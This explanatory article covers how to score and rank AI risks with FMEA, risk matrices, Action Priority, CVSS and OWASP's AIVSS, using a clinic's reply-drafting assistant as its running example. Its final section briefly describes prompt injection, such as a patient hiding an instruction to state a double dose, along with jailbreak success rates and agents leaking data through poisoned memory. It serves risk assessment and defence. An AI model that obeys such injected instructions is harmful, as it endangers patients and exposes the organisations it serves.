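# Ranking AI risks and judging which are acceptable: scores, thresholds and re-audits

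## What risk scores, rankings and thresholds are

In a risk assessment of an AI system, assessors try to list the ways the system can cause harm, estimate how serious each one is, and decide which ones its owners may accept. The result is usually a table. Each row describes one way the system can fail, a few columns hold numbers or words such as "high" and "low", and the rows are sorted by priority. Engineers in aviation, car making and medicine have used such tables for decades. Companies and auditors now make them for chatbots, image classifiers and large language models, which generate text from patterns in vast amounts of writing.

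Such tables are easy to misread because a number in them may be a measured quantity, a rank or a limit that somebody chose, and all three look alike.

### Risk as likelihood and severity

Safety engineers define risk as a combination of how likely harm is and how bad it would be. This definition appears in Guide 51, a document from the standards bodies ISO and IEC that many product safety standards are based on. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) applies it to AI, defining risk as the likelihood of events that AI causes or makes worse, combined with the severity of their outcomes. ISO 31000, a standard for managing organisations, defines risk more broadly as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which can include good surprises. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) gives priority to Guide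 51 because it deals with harm to people. That seems the right choice for an assessor who has to say whether a system is safe.

Ranking risks requires considering both likelihood and severity. Suppose a clinic uses a language model to draft replies to patients' messages, and a clinician reads each draft, corrects it if necessary and sends it. Clumsy wording might appear every day without hurting anyone, while a draft that tells a patient with chest pain to wait for next week's appointment might appear once a year and lead to a death. An assessor who considered only frequency would put the wording first, and one who considered only severity would treat a fatal error that happens every year the same as one that happens every century.

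A likelihood also has to refer to a specific scenario. Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick's 1981 account of risk, which Touzet and colleagues draw on, includes the scenario, a description of what can happen, as a third element alongside likelihood and consequence. For the clinic, the chance that a draft contains a wrong dose is usually much higher than the chance that a patient swallows one. If an assessor writes only "likelihood: 0.2%", readers can't tell which of these chances it refers to.

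### Failure modes, registers and residual risk

A failure mode is a specific way in which a system or one of its parts can go wrong. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, mention Air Canada's chatbot, which gave inaccurate information about bereavement fares. The failure mode is "states a fare rule that the airline does not have". The cause may be that the model writes fluent answers without checking them against the airline's policy, and the effect is that a traveller buys a ticket on false terms. Assessors record cause, mode and effect separately because a safeguard can act on any of them.

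A system can fail even when no single part looks broken. Pan and colleagues describe a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure, a language model that presents it as current, and a technician who follows it. Each does roughly what its designers or employers expect, but the repair is still wrong. The assessor therefore has to examine how the parts interact, including the people.

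What counts as a failure depends on what the system is for, so someone has to write down a definition first. Pan and colleagues count a correct answer based on unsound reasoning as a failure. They count it as a success when a system detects that it lacks support for an answer and passes the question to a human. By that standard, the clinic's assistant works properly when it leaves a draft blank and prompts the clinician to reply. A product team that measures only how many drafts the assistant completes would record this as a fault.

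The term comes from reliability engineering and assumes there is no attacker, as *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) notes. If someone might deliberately use a system to cause harm, the assessor also has to ask who would try and how, which is called threat modelling.

Assessors keep their findings in a risk register, a dated record of the identified risks with their scores, evidence and controls. One row of the clinic's register might read: "The model copies a dose from an old prescription, so the draft states the wrong dose and the patient takes too much. The clinician compares each draft with the current prescription." Ziosi and colleagues want the register to also include the scope and assumptions of the exercise, the methods the assessors used, and a version history. Without those entries, a later reader cannot tell whether the assessors ruled out a missing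 risk or never thought of it.

Inherent risk is the risk that would exist without any safeguards, and residual risk is what remains when the safeguards are working. Suppose the clinic's assistant drafts 10,000 replies a month and 20 of them state a wrong dose. If clinicians sent every draft unread, all 20 wrong doses would reach patients. If they read the drafts and catch 18, two get through. If they grow tired and catch only 15, five get through, even though the model hasn't changed. These figures cover only the likelihood half of the risk, since checking drafts doesn't change how dangerous a wrong dose is.

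A residual risk figure therefore depends on judgments about the safeguard as well as the AI. There is little evidence of how well many AI safeguards work. Ziosi and colleagues note that developers introduced many of them recently and that some have no sustained record of use in real conditions. Safeguards also tend to stop one form of a failure but miss a similar one. For example, Deloitte Australia delivered a report to the government that contained nonexistent references, apparently generated by AI. An editor who looks up every reference would remove those, but could still miss a genuine article that does not support the sentence citing it. The residual risk includes this second kind of error.

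### Identifying, scoring, ranking and judging

An assessment involves finding the failure modes, scoring them, ranking them, and deciding which are acceptable. People often conflate these four tasks, but each can go wrong in its own way. In ISO 31000's vocabulary, which Ziosi and colleagues follow, finding failure modes is risk identification, scoring them is part of risk analysis, and deciding which are acceptable belongs to risk evaluation.

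Identifying risks produces a list of them, without scores. Internal auditors often build the list by going through a process with the people who run it and asking what could go wrong at each step. They may also start from a published catalogue of AI risks or a database of past incidents. Neither source is complete. Catalogues can give a false impression of covering everything, and incident databases lean towards events that attracted public attention. Older methods have the most difficulty with AI at this step. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), classical risk assessment assumes that engineers can broadly identify the failure modes in advance, which fits language models poorly because they work in open-ended settings and can fail in ways that hide the error. A failure mode missing from the list is never scored, however carefully the later steps are done.

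Scoring means rating each item, and most schemes rate severity and likelihood. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), an engineering method, usually adds a third rating for how hard the failure is to catch in time, then multiplies the three to get a risk priority number.

Ranking sorts the scored items, which helps in deciding what to test or repair first. It only compares the items with one another and adds no new information about the world, so the top-ranked failure mode could be trivial or lethal.

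An acceptance criterion is any rule for deciding whether a risk may be accepted, and it has to come from outside the list. In the process that Ziosi and colleagues describe, the organisation sets its criteria during planning, before the analysis starts. A team that chooses its limit after seeing the scores can pick one that its product already meets. If a risk fails the criterion, the team adds safeguards and assesses it again.

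The last two steps are easy to confuse. The internal audit framework in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) includes a chart on which auditors combine likelihood and severity to mark each risk "high", "mid" or "low". The marks set priorities, but a hurried reader may take "low" to mean "acceptable", which the chart does not establish. Raji and colleagues acknowledge that when auditors find that a classifier works less well for some groups than for others, the technical team will want to know how close to parity is close enough, and in 2020 the field had no settled answer.

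### Ordinal and ratio scales

Suppose three runners finish a race in 40, 41 and 60 minutes. Their places (first, second and third) form an ordinal scale, which gives an order but no distances or ratios. The places don't show that the second runner finished one minute after the winner and the third nineteen minutes after that, and it makes no sense to say that third place is three times first place. The times form a ratio scale, where a minute is the same length everywhere and zero means no time at all, so we can say that the last runner took one and a half times as long as the winner.

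Averaging ranks can mislead because ranks don't record the size of the gaps between places. A runner who comes first in one race and fourth in the next has an average place of 2.5, which is worse than the average of 2 for a rival who comes second in both. But if the first runner beat the rival by 15 minutes in the first race and lost to the rival by two minutes in the second, the first runner's total time was lower.

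Ratings from 1 to 10 give an order, like finishing places in a race. An assessor who gives a missed emergency a severity of 8 and a confusing reply a severity of 4 has judged the emergency to be worse, but has not shown that it is twice as bad. An assessor can test whether a conclusion depends on the choice of labels by replacing 1, 2, 3 with 1, 5, 50, which keep the same order, and seeing whether the conclusion changes. The number of patients per 100,000 messages who end up in hospital is different, because doubling it means that twice as many patients are hospitalized for the same number of messages.

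Many official risk assessments fall between verbal description and measurement. Touzet and colleagues call this approach semi-quantitative because assessors put numbers on what are really categories. Their example is the United Kingdom's National Risk Register, which places threats from pandemics to cyber attacks on a single grid of impact and likelihood. The grid lets readers compare very different threats at a glance, but it can also give a false sense of precision, as Ziosi and colleagues warn of numerical scores generally.

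### From a military procedure to AI audits

FMEA is the best known of these methods and the source of much of their vocabulary. IEEE's short summary, *Failure Mode And Effect Analysis (FMEA)*, traces it to the US military in the 1940s and a written procedure of 1949, MIL-P-1629. Other accounts place the formal method about a decade later, when aerospace engineers needed it. The Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980) was a fuller military standard. Analysts first documented the probable failures and traced the effect of each on the system, then ranked them in a separate "criticality analysis". The department withdrew the standard in 1998, according to a 2024 comment by Richard Harpster on a Quality Digest article about the method's history. Harpster thought the standard had been ineffective.

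By then the method had long been used outside the military. According to *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), Ford brought it to the car industry in the mid-1970s, and Toyota later developed its own version. Hospitals began using it in the early 1990s, according to *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012).

Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) came late to AI auditing. In 2020, Raji and colleagues, several of them then at Google, knew of no case in which anyone had used it to examine the ethical risks of AI in large-scale production. They proposed that auditors start an FMEA early in an internal audit, use it to choose what to test first, and update it with the results. They imagined two clients. One wants a photo booth that takes the picture when the customer smiles. Even this seemingly harmless product has failure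 modes that a test of average accuracy could miss, since it may exclude autistic customers or people from cultures where one does not smile for a formal portrait. The other client wants a tool to screen reports of child abuse, where a false alarm may separate a family and a missed case may lead to a child's death. The auditors might recommend retraining the photo booth's model on more varied faces and cancelling the screening project.

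Lu and colleagues included FMEA in their 2023 catalogue of good practice, but cautioned that it relies on the experts' knowledge and cannot detect complex failures of the whole system because it works upwards from single parts. Pan and colleagues respond to the second problem with an "AI-FMEA" that looks for failures at four levels: the technical components, the loop in which an AI agent plans and acts, the agent's behaviour towards the limits set for it, and the network of agents and people around it. Only comparative trials could show whether assessors who use the four levels find more of the failures that matter.

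### Scores, ranks and thresholds in use

A score is a number or label that an assessor gives a failure mode to show how severe, how frequent or how hard to catch it is. A failure mode's rank is its place in the sorted list. A risk threshold is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. For example, Ziosi and colleagues cite a US aviation limit of one in a billion per flight hour on the probability of failures that prevent safe flight and landing. A capability threshold is a level of model ability, for instance at breaking into computer systems, at which a developer has to add safeguards. It serves as a stand-in for risk.

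Capability is a loose stand-in for risk, because the harm a capable model does also depends on who can use it, what they want and which defences they face. Touzet and colleagues argue that capabilities are sources of risk and should be inputs to a risk estimate.

Internal auditors, who work for the company that builds the system, mostly use scores and ranks. They can see training data and design documents that outsiders rarely get, but they share an interest with the people whose work they examine. In medical and product safety, the paperwork carries legal weight. US law requires makers of medical devices to keep procedures for controlling their designs, and the file for each device includes a risk assessment that the maker must update as new risks emerge. A device's intended use determines how much scrutiny it gets, with tongue depressors getting the least and deep brain implants the most.

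Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, publish safety frameworks that rely mainly on capability thresholds. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which helps developers comply with the EU's AI Act, calls for acceptance criteria with a safety margin. This margin is a gap between the estimated risk and the limit that allows for error and change. The Code lets developers state their risk estimates as a score, a grid or a probability distribution, so a regulator may receive "moderate" from one company and a percentage range from another.

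A single product can fall under several of these regimes. The company that supplies the language model for the clinic's assistant may have tested the model against capability thresholds for cyber attacks and biological weapons, but the clinic's own auditors still have to find out how often the assistant gets a dose wrong.

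## Turning a list of failure modes into scores

In FMEA, assessors first decide which system they are examining, list its failure modes with their causes and effects, and write down what each rating will mean. If they start rating before agreeing on those meanings, nobody can check the scores later. They then rate every failure mode for severity, occurrence and detection, combine the three ratings into a score, and sort the list by score.

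### Setting the boundary and listing the failures

VDA QMC's *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (2023), a guide from the German automotive association's quality centre, describes the car industry's current seven-step procedure. Engineers first set the boundaries of the analysis. They then break the product or process into parts and state what each part is for before they ask how it can fail. In the remaining steps, they rate the risks, reduce them and document the results.

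The clinic's assistant is one part of a longer process. A patient's message arrives, software fetches parts of that patient's record, the model writes a draft, a clinician reads and edits it, and the patient acts on the reply. The clinic puts all of these steps inside the boundary of its analysis. If it examined the model alone, it could not rate detection, because the clinician who catches the errors would be outside that boundary. The clinic leaves out deliberate attackers for now.

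*Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (Mercolli, Rominger and Shi, 2022) draws a similar map for a hospital where a machine-learning model helps read scans, for example by marking possible tumours, and physicians decide on the treatment. The method comes from radiotherapy, where staff must run very complex machines safely. The map covers the whole process because bad outcomes often come from how the work is organised rather than from a technical fault.

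The assessors then go through the map step by step, noting failures, causes and effects. The American Association of Physicists in Medicine's *TG100 Implementation Guide* works through one small step, loading scans into the software that plans a radiation treatment. Someone could load another patient's scans, the wrong scans of the right patient, or a corrupt file. The first mistake might come from clicking on the wrong name, and the second from poor training or a misunderstanding between colleagues. The guide scores causes separately when they occur at different rates, but gives them the same severity when they would affect the patient in the same way.

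The team also has to choose a level of detail and keep to it. Barsalou (2022) points out in *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority* that the same event can be a cause, a failure mode or an effect, depending on where in the chain the analyst looks. For example, "the software fetches an old medication list" is a failure mode for the engineers who maintain the record search, but a cause for the clinic's assessors, whose failure mode is a draft with the wrong dose.

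The six failure modes scored below are a small sample of what the clinic would need to consider. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Use of failure mode and effects analysis for risk analysis*, found 44 failure modes in nine steps of handling trial drugs at a Beijing hospital pharmacy.

FMEA traces the effects of single failures, so Mercolli and colleagues add a fault tree, a diagram that starts from the harm and works backwards to the combinations of events that could cause it. In their tree, a model error leads to a wrong prescription only if the physicians also fail to notice it. The hospital can use the tree to see where a better check would block the error.

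### Why ratings need rates

An anchor is the written description of what a rating means. Some teams use only words. Waseem, Ul Islam and colleagues (2025), in *Data-driven FMEA approach for hazard identification and risk evaluation in digital health*, anchor occurrence with terms such as "rare", "medium" and "frequent", and detection with terms such as "easy to medium". They describe the detectability of three failures as medium, but rate data transmission errors 4, incorrect data entry 5 and unauthorised access 6. They rate transmission errors 8 for severity and 7 for occurrence, so "medium" detectability could give a product of 224 with a detection rating of 4, or 336 with a rating of 6.

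Mercolli and colleagues tie their scores to rates. An occurrence score of 1 means that a failure happens in fewer than 0.01% of cases, and a 10 means that it happens in more than 5%. A detection score of 1 means that the chance of a failure going unnoticed is below 1 in 10,000, and a 10 means that it is above 1 in 5. If an assessor gives a failure an occurrence score of 1 and a count then finds it in 0.3% of cases, the score is clearly wrong, whereas the same count could not disprove a rating of "rare" that had no rate attached.

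Mercolli and colleagues' worked example also shows how to handle missing information. They rate one failure, a faulty prediction from a model that is too sensitive to small changes in the input, 3 for occurrence, 8 for severity and 10 for detection, for a product of 240. The next highest product among the model's own failures is 30, for unsuitable input. They deliberately assume the worst for detection because the hospital in the example knows nothing about how robust the model is. They also ignore existing checks in the first round, to avoid giving credit to safeguards that may not work. In a second round, evidence that physicians catch the errors could lower the detection rating. Lowering it from 10 to 3 would cut the product to 72 without any change to the model. They chose these values for illustration and warn readers not to copy them.

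A rate can also be the wrong kind of rate. Zhang and colleagues count occurrences over time, and their top rating of 5 means at least once a week. That suits a pharmacy where staff handle a modest number of deliveries and prescriptions. The clinic's assistant writes 10,000 drafts a month, 20 of them with a wrong dose, or about five a week. On a weekly scale, the wrong dose would get the top rating, and so would almost everything else that the assistant does badly. The clinic therefore counts failures per 10,000 drafts, and writes these anchors before it rates anything:

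| Rating | Severity: worst realistic effect on the patient | Occurrence: drafts affected per 10,000 | Detection: share of failures that the clinician misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Under 10 | Under 1% |
| 2 | Short wait or annoyance | 10–24 | 1–2% |
| 3 | Has to write or call again | 25–49 | 3–4% |
| 4 | Unnecessary visit | 50–99 | 5–9% |
| 5 | Mild, brief harm | 100–249 | 10–19% |
| 6 | Delayed care, temporary harm | 250–499 | 20–29% |
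| 7 | Harm that needs treatment | 500–999 | 30–44% |
| 8 | Serious or lasting harm, including loss of privacy | 1,000–2,499 | 45–59% |
| 9 | Danger to life | 2,500–4,999 | 60–79% |
| 10 | Death | 5,000 or more | 80% or more |

The clinicians catch 18 of the 20 wrong doses, so they miss 10%. On the clinic's scale, this failure gets a 2 for occurrence and a 5 for detection, which multiplied by a severity of 10 gives a score of 100. On the radiotherapy scale that Mercolli and colleagues use, the same two rates would get a 6 and a 7, and the score would be 420. Anyone who reports a score therefore has to report its anchors too, and scores from two organisations are comparable only if their anchors match.

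### Six failure modes of the clinic's assistant

With all three ratings running from 1 to 10, the risk priority number (RPN), S × O × D, can range from 1 to 1,000. The clinic rates the system as it works now, with a clinician reading each draft, and gets this order:

| Failure mode | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worse replies for non-native speakers | 6: misunderstood advice delays care | 5: only some patients write in a second language | 8: a single draft looks normal | 240 |
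| Unclear wording | 3: the patient has to ask again | 8: drafts are often long and technical | 7: the clinician already knows what is meant | 168 |
| Missed urgent symptom | 9: waiting can endanger life | 3: few messages mention one in passing | 6: the reader has to notice an omission | 162 |
| Wrong dose | 10: an overdose can kill | 2: 20 in 10,000 drafts | 5: the prescription is there to compare | 100 |
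| Another patient's data shown | 8: a private diagnosis gets out | 1: two records have to be mixed up | 9: a plausible test result raises no suspicion | 72 |
| Slow response | 2: a short wait | 7: the system slows at busy hours | 1: the clinician is waiting for the draft | 14 |

The top-ranked failure is visible only to someone who compares many replies to native and non-native speakers. A clinician reading drafts one by one would miss it, because a reply that uses idioms or skips an explanation may be adequate for most patients, and the clinician has no other version to compare it with. Wrong dose has the highest severity but ranks fourth because it is fairly rare and clinicians usually catch it.

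These ratings are the clinic's estimates, and published evidence supports some better than others. The high occurrence rating for unclear wording is plausible. In real-world pilots covered by *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, clinicians edited nearly all the AI drafts they sent, and the drafts were generally longer than replies clinicians wrote themselves. But clinicians edit for many reasons, so the review does not give a specific rate for unclear wording.

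The evidence for rating the disclosure of another patient's data as a 1 is thin. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* includes a simulated study of messages from teenage patients and the adults who use their accounts. The model disclosed unsolicited confidential information in fewer than 1% of cases, which could mean any rating from 1 to 4 on the clinic's scale. Telling a parent something that a teenager wanted to keep private is also a different failure from mixing up two patients' records. To support its rating, the clinic would have to count its own cases.

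Detection is the most doubtful column. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes from speech, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. That leaves about one in eight, which is close to the clinic's estimate for wrong doses. It also reports that omissions may be especially hard to spot, which supports a worse rating for the missed symptom than for the wrong dose. But the PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a study much closer to the clinic's situation, in which physicians checking AI-drafted replies to patients missed two thirds of the erroneous ones on average. That miss rate would be a 9 on the clinic's scale, so the clinic's ratings of 5 and 6 look optimistic until it has tested its own staff.

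Several people should do the rating, because they know different parts of the process and may disagree. Zhang and colleagues had five raters score every failure mode separately and took the median. In *Investigating the Effect of Hospital Infection Control Informatization*, nine raters scored alone and then met to agree on final numbers. Scoring alone first lets raters form their own opinions before a senior colleague's can sway them.

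### Other ways to combine the ratings

The product of the three ratings is popular because a spreadsheet can calculate it and it gives a long list a fine-grained ranking. But it treats the ratings as equally important and multiplies numbers that are only ranks, which Mercolli and colleagues themselves question. Other methods use the same kinds of ratings differently.

A risk matrix is a grid with severity along one side and likelihood along the other. The team places each failure in a cell and reads off a level such as "high" or "low". *Systematizing the risk management process in clinical radiotherapy practice* (Kornek, Hoinkis and colleagues, 2024) uses five levels on each side, making 25 cells. It defines likelihood as how often the failure leads to harm, which already accounts for how often staff catch it. For the clinic's wrong dose, an assessor would start from the two drafts in 10,000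 that get past the clinician, then estimate how often a patient takes the dose and is harmed.

The matrix stays close to the definition of risk as likelihood and severity, and a manager can read it at a glance. But it may put a rare failure that is hard to catch in the same cell as a common one that is easy to catch, even though the first needs a better check and the second needs a better model. The team should therefore keep separate occurrence and detection ratings in the register, even if it presents the results as a matrix.

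In June 2019, AIAG (2019), the American car industry's standards group, announced a joint handbook with its German counterpart that replaces the product of S, O and D with a look-up table called Action Priority. AIAG's *(FMEA) Failure Mode & Effects Analysis* lists General Motors, Ford, BMW and Volkswagen among the carmakers that now accept the handbook. The team looks up each failure mode's combination of S, O and D in the table, which gives a priority of "high", "medium" or "low". For a high priority, the team must act or record a strong justification for not acting. For a medium priority, it should do one or the other. For a low priority, action is optional.

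The table gives most weight to severity, then to occurrence, and least to detection. Barsalou illustrates the difference with two failures whose scores each multiply to 120. One has severity 10, occurrence 6 and detection 2, and threatens someone's life. The other has severity 2, occurrence 6 and detection 10, and customers would barely notice it. The table rates the first high and the second low.

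To test whether the table saves work, Barsalou also generated 10,000 random combinations of ratings. The table rated 3,199 of them high priority and about 5,300 high or medium, while 5,141 had a product of at least 100, a cut-off Barsalou chose only for the comparison. A company that acts only on high priorities would therefore have fewer failures to deal with, but one that also acts on medium priorities would save no work. Real ratings are not random, so each company's saving will depend on the kinds of failure it has.

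Applied to the clinic's ratings, the table puts four failures at medium: the worse replies for non-native speakers, the unclear wording, the missed urgent symptom and the wrong dose. The other two are low. The clinic is therefore expected to act on four failures or explain why not, but the table doesn't show which to address first. A detection rating of 7 or more would move both the missed symptom and the wrong dose to high.

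The clinic should be wary of the "low" rating for another patient's data. In the car industry's table, every failure with an occurrence score of 1 is rated low, however severe it is. That makes sense if a 1 means that the cause practically cannot happen, as it may in car manufacturing, but on the clinic's scale a 1 covers up to nine drafts a month. A team that uses the table must also use the car industry's anchors, or check that its own anchors mean much the same.

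Some teams add a rule that any failure with a top severity rating needs attention, whatever its product. Before 2019 the car industry applied such a rule to severities of 9 and 10, according to Quality Digest's *AIAG/VDA's FMEA Manual Major Advance* (2020). Zhang and colleagues singled out roughly the top 70% of failure modes by product, plus any with the maximum severity of 5 on their five-point scale. The severity rule added two failures, one of which was a pharmacist failing to notice that a drug shipment had arrived without a temperature monitor. That failure was rated 5 for severity but 1 for both occurrence and detection, so its product was 5 and it ranked last of the 44.

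A severity rule protects against low guesses about occurrence or detection, which are often the ratings with the least evidence. But it can fill the list with unlikely disasters, especially if raters imagine the worst possible outcome for every failure. Which failures it adds depends on the limit. A limit of 9 would pick out the clinic's missed symptom and wrong dose. *Application of an updated severity‐based FMEA approach to Radiation Therapy QA* counts a failure as high-risk if its severity is at least 8 or its product is in the top quarter. A limit of 8 would add the failure involving another patient's data, which is fifth in the clinic's ranking and low in the car industry's table.

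Kornek and colleagues applied the matrix, the product and Action Priority to the same radiotherapy hazard, in which staff override a safety lock after loading the wrong reference image. With all three methods, they recommended that two people check before anyone overrides the lock. That check lowered the product from 30 to 20 and also lowered the matrix level, but Action Priority was low both before and after. Action Priority has only three broad categories, so a small improvement can lower the product without changing the category. The sensible choice for the clinic is to sort by the product and also review every failure with a severity of 8 or more. This adds only one or two failures to the top of its list. AAPM's guide likewise recommends looking at failures sorted both by severity and by product.

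### Using the scores in an audit

The FMEA that Raji and colleagues proposed in 2020 is part of an internal audit with five stages: scoping, mapping, collecting documents, testing and reflection. During scoping, the auditors review what the product is for and whom it could affect. They begin the FMEA during mapping, when they interview the engineers and study how the product was developed. The first ratings are therefore informed guesses made before testing.

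In the mapping stage, the auditors of the smile-triggered photo booth identify customers it may exclude. They then collect documents about the training data, a set of celebrity photographs, and find that about 78% of the faces belong to people aged 45 or younger, so they add older people to the groups they will test. In the testing stage, they try pictures designed to confuse the model in the ways listed in the FMEA. Besides retraining the model, they consider turning the smile trigger off by default and letting customers turn it on, which would limit the harm even if the model still made mistakes.

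The auditors test the tool that screens reports of child abuse on profiles of many different people, varying details linked to race or income to see whether the prediction changes. A false alarm from this tool can break up a family, while one in the photo booth would only waste a picture. Severity therefore depends on how people use a model, so a company that sells one model to both clients cannot copy the severity rating from one client's table to the other's.

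In the reflection stage, the auditors compare the updated analysis with the company's principles and agree with the engineers on what to fix. Raji and colleagues suggest estimating how likely a failure is from how often it occurs in adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the system fail. This is a poor way to set the occurrence rating, which depends on how often the failure happens in ordinary use. If testers write 200 messages to trick the clinic's assistant into a wrong dose and 30 succeed, they learn a lot about how it fails, but they can't conclude that it fails in 15% of ordinary drafts. To set the rating, the clinic needs a large random sample of real messages, because even 500 drafts would contain only one wrong dose on average.

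Detection needs its own test. The clinic could put known errors into practice drafts that never go to patients, mix these drafts with sound ones, and count how many errors its clinicians miss under normal time pressure. If they missed two thirds of the overlooked urgent symptoms, like the physicians in the study of AI-drafted replies, the detection rating for that failure would rise from 6 to 9. Its product would rise from 162 to 243, moving it from third place to first, just above worse replies to non-native speakers at 240.

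## Scoring jailbreaks, security flaws and failures of AI agents

Suppose the clinic now considers deliberate attackers, which it left out of its first analysis. A patient who wants more painkillers could write a message that looks ordinary but includes an instruction to the model, such as to state double the prescribed dose. Security researchers call this prompt injection. A jailbreak is a related trick that uses an unusual prompt to get past a model's safeguards, so that it helps with something its developer meant to block.

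### Failures without a natural rate

In the earlier example, 30 of the testers' 200 trick messages produced a wrong dose. That 15% is the chance that an attack works once somebody tries it. The number of failures in real use also depends on how many attackers there are and how hard they try, which the clinic can't learn from a random sample of last month's messages. If nobody tries, there are no such failures. If one determined patient sends ten different messages, each with an independent 15% chance of working, there is about an 80% chance that at least one works, and the patient can then reuse that message or post it online. The clinic therefore leaves the occurrence column blank for this failure and writes "30 of 200 test attacks" in its register, with a description of the test.

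Gray Swan, a security company, publishes its test results in the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. A single attempt to break a model's safeguards against helping with chemical weapons has a 5.7% chance of success against Google's Gemini 4 Neon and a 1.4% chance against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Gray Swan takes its attacks from public competitions, so these figures measure resistance to practised attackers, not the share of conversations in which somebody gets help with a weapon.

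The nonprofit FAR.AI instead measures the effort a jailbreak takes. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates what an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak four models reliably. Two could be jailbroken for under $300 each, but FAR.AI found no reliable jailbreak for the other two. These estimates help an assessor judge who could afford an attack, but not how many people will attempt one.

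An AI agent carries out a task over many steps, often using tools such as email or a database. If an agent makes a mistake in 1% of its steps and a task takes 20 steps, about 18% of tasks contain a mistake, assuming the mistakes are independent. On the clinic's scale, a 1% mistake rate is rated 5 and an 18% rate is rated 8, so the same agent could get either rating. An occurrence rating therefore means little unless the assessors say whether they are counting steps or tasks.

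### How CVSS scores a software flaw

The software industry has long had to rank security flaws without knowing who will exploit them. It usually uses the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), whose base score does not include how often a flaw is exploited.

In version 4.0, an analyst answers eleven questions about a flaw. Five concern the difficulty of the attack: where the attacker must be, how complex the attack is, whether it depends on special conditions, what access rights it requires, and whether another person must act for it to work. The other six concern damage to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of the flawed system, and to the same three properties of other systems the attack can reach. Each answer is a letter, and the analyst publishes the whole string so that others can dispute any answer.

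A calculator turns the string into a score from 0 to 10. It looks up a score that experts assigned to similar combinations of answers and adjusts it slightly, rather than adding up the answers. Scores of 9.0 and above are critical, 7.0 to 8.9 high, 4.0 to 6.9 medium, and anything lower but above zero is low.

OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes software security guidance, scores several example flaws involving agents. In one, which has a base score of 9.4, an attacker on the internet without an account gives an agent malicious instructions, and the agent uses its coding tools to infect a company's internal systems. Another has a base score of 8.7 because the attacker needs an ordinary user account and can take over only one system.

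A high base score therefore means that an attack would be fairly easy and do a lot of damage, not that one is likely. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* contrasts CVSS with FAIR, a method that estimates how often attackers will act and how much they will cost their victims. Neither method fit AI well as of that 2026 review, because both assume human attackers whose abilities change slowly. An attack that requires rare expertise today may need only a capable model next year, which would make the flaw's difficulty ratings outdated even though the software hadn't changed.

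### Adding the agent's powers to the score

OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) starts from the CVSS base score and raises it according to what the agent can do. It does this because a flaw in a program that only displays reports becomes more dangerous in an agent that can read a database, interpret the contents and email them to a competitor.

In version 0.8, from March 2026, assessors rate ten factors as 0, 0.5 or 1:

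- acting without human approval
- control over outside tools
- taking instructions in ordinary language
- using information about its surroundings
- unpredictability
- opacity
- memory that lasts between sessions
- switching identities or access rights
- working with other agents
- changing its own instructions, tools or code

They add up the ratings and calculate the score in two steps:

Uplift = (10 − base score) × (factor sum ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

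AIVSS score = (base score + uplift) × mitigation factor

The threat multiplier replaces frequency. It is 1.00 if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists, and 0.50 if the attack is only theoretical. OWASP sets the first two values close together because an attack on an agent may be a few sentences that anyone can copy, and other AI systems can turn a description of a flaw into a working attack. The mitigation factor is 1.00 for weak or missing safeguards, 0.83 for partial ones, and 0.67 for strong, tested ones.

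In OWASP's example of a poisoned memory, a disgruntled employee plants false material in the database that a company's public relations agent consults, and the agent leaks internal information. The attack is complex and requires high access rights, so the base score is only 5.8. The ten factors add up to 7.5. With a demonstrated attack and no safeguards, the uplift is 4.2 × 0.75 × 0.97, or about 3.06, which brings the final score to 8.9 and raises the flaw's severity from medium to high.

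One of those ten ratings is questionable. OWASP gives the agent a full 1 for changing itself, on the grounds that it draws on an altered database, but OWASP's criteria reserve a 1 for agents that can alter their tools or control flow, or that write and run code. A rating of 0 would lower the score to 8.4, which is still high.

The threat multiplier can matter more when a score is near the edge of a band. If attackers were already exploiting the flaw, its score would be 8.95, which rounds up to 9.0 and makes it critical. OWASP advises assessors to treat scores within a band as equal and never to average them, because the scores are ordinal. This is sensible, but it means a flaw scored 8.9 gets the same priority as one scored 7.0, but a different priority from one scored 9.0.

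The formula also brings the scores of a powerful agent's flaws closer together. If the public relations agent kept its factor sum of 7.5, a flaw with a base score of only 1 would end up at 7.5, which is also high. OWASP reads such a jump as a sign that the agent's powers are the main problem, and recommends restricting them before patching the flaw. This is good advice for choosing a remedy, but less helpful to a team that has already decided to keep the agent as it is and wants to know which flaws to repair first.

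The formula multiplies the whole score by 0.67 when safeguards are strong, so even the worst flaw behind them scores at most 6.7, which is medium. OWASP describes the 0.67 as a provisional value that its contributors agreed on and plan to check against experience. An assessor should therefore have good evidence before calling a safeguard strong.

Suppose the clinic's assistant has a flaw with the same base score of 5.8. The assistant only reads records, keeps no memory between messages and sends nothing without a clinician. It might get 0.5 for each of four factors (ordinary language, surroundings, unpredictability and opacity) and 0 for the rest, for a score of 6.6. If the clinic let it send replies by itself, its rating for acting without approval would rise to 1 and its rating for tools to 0.5. Its score would then be 7.2, which is high. The formula accounts for the added danger of removing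 the clinician, which the base score misses.

### Grading jailbreaks

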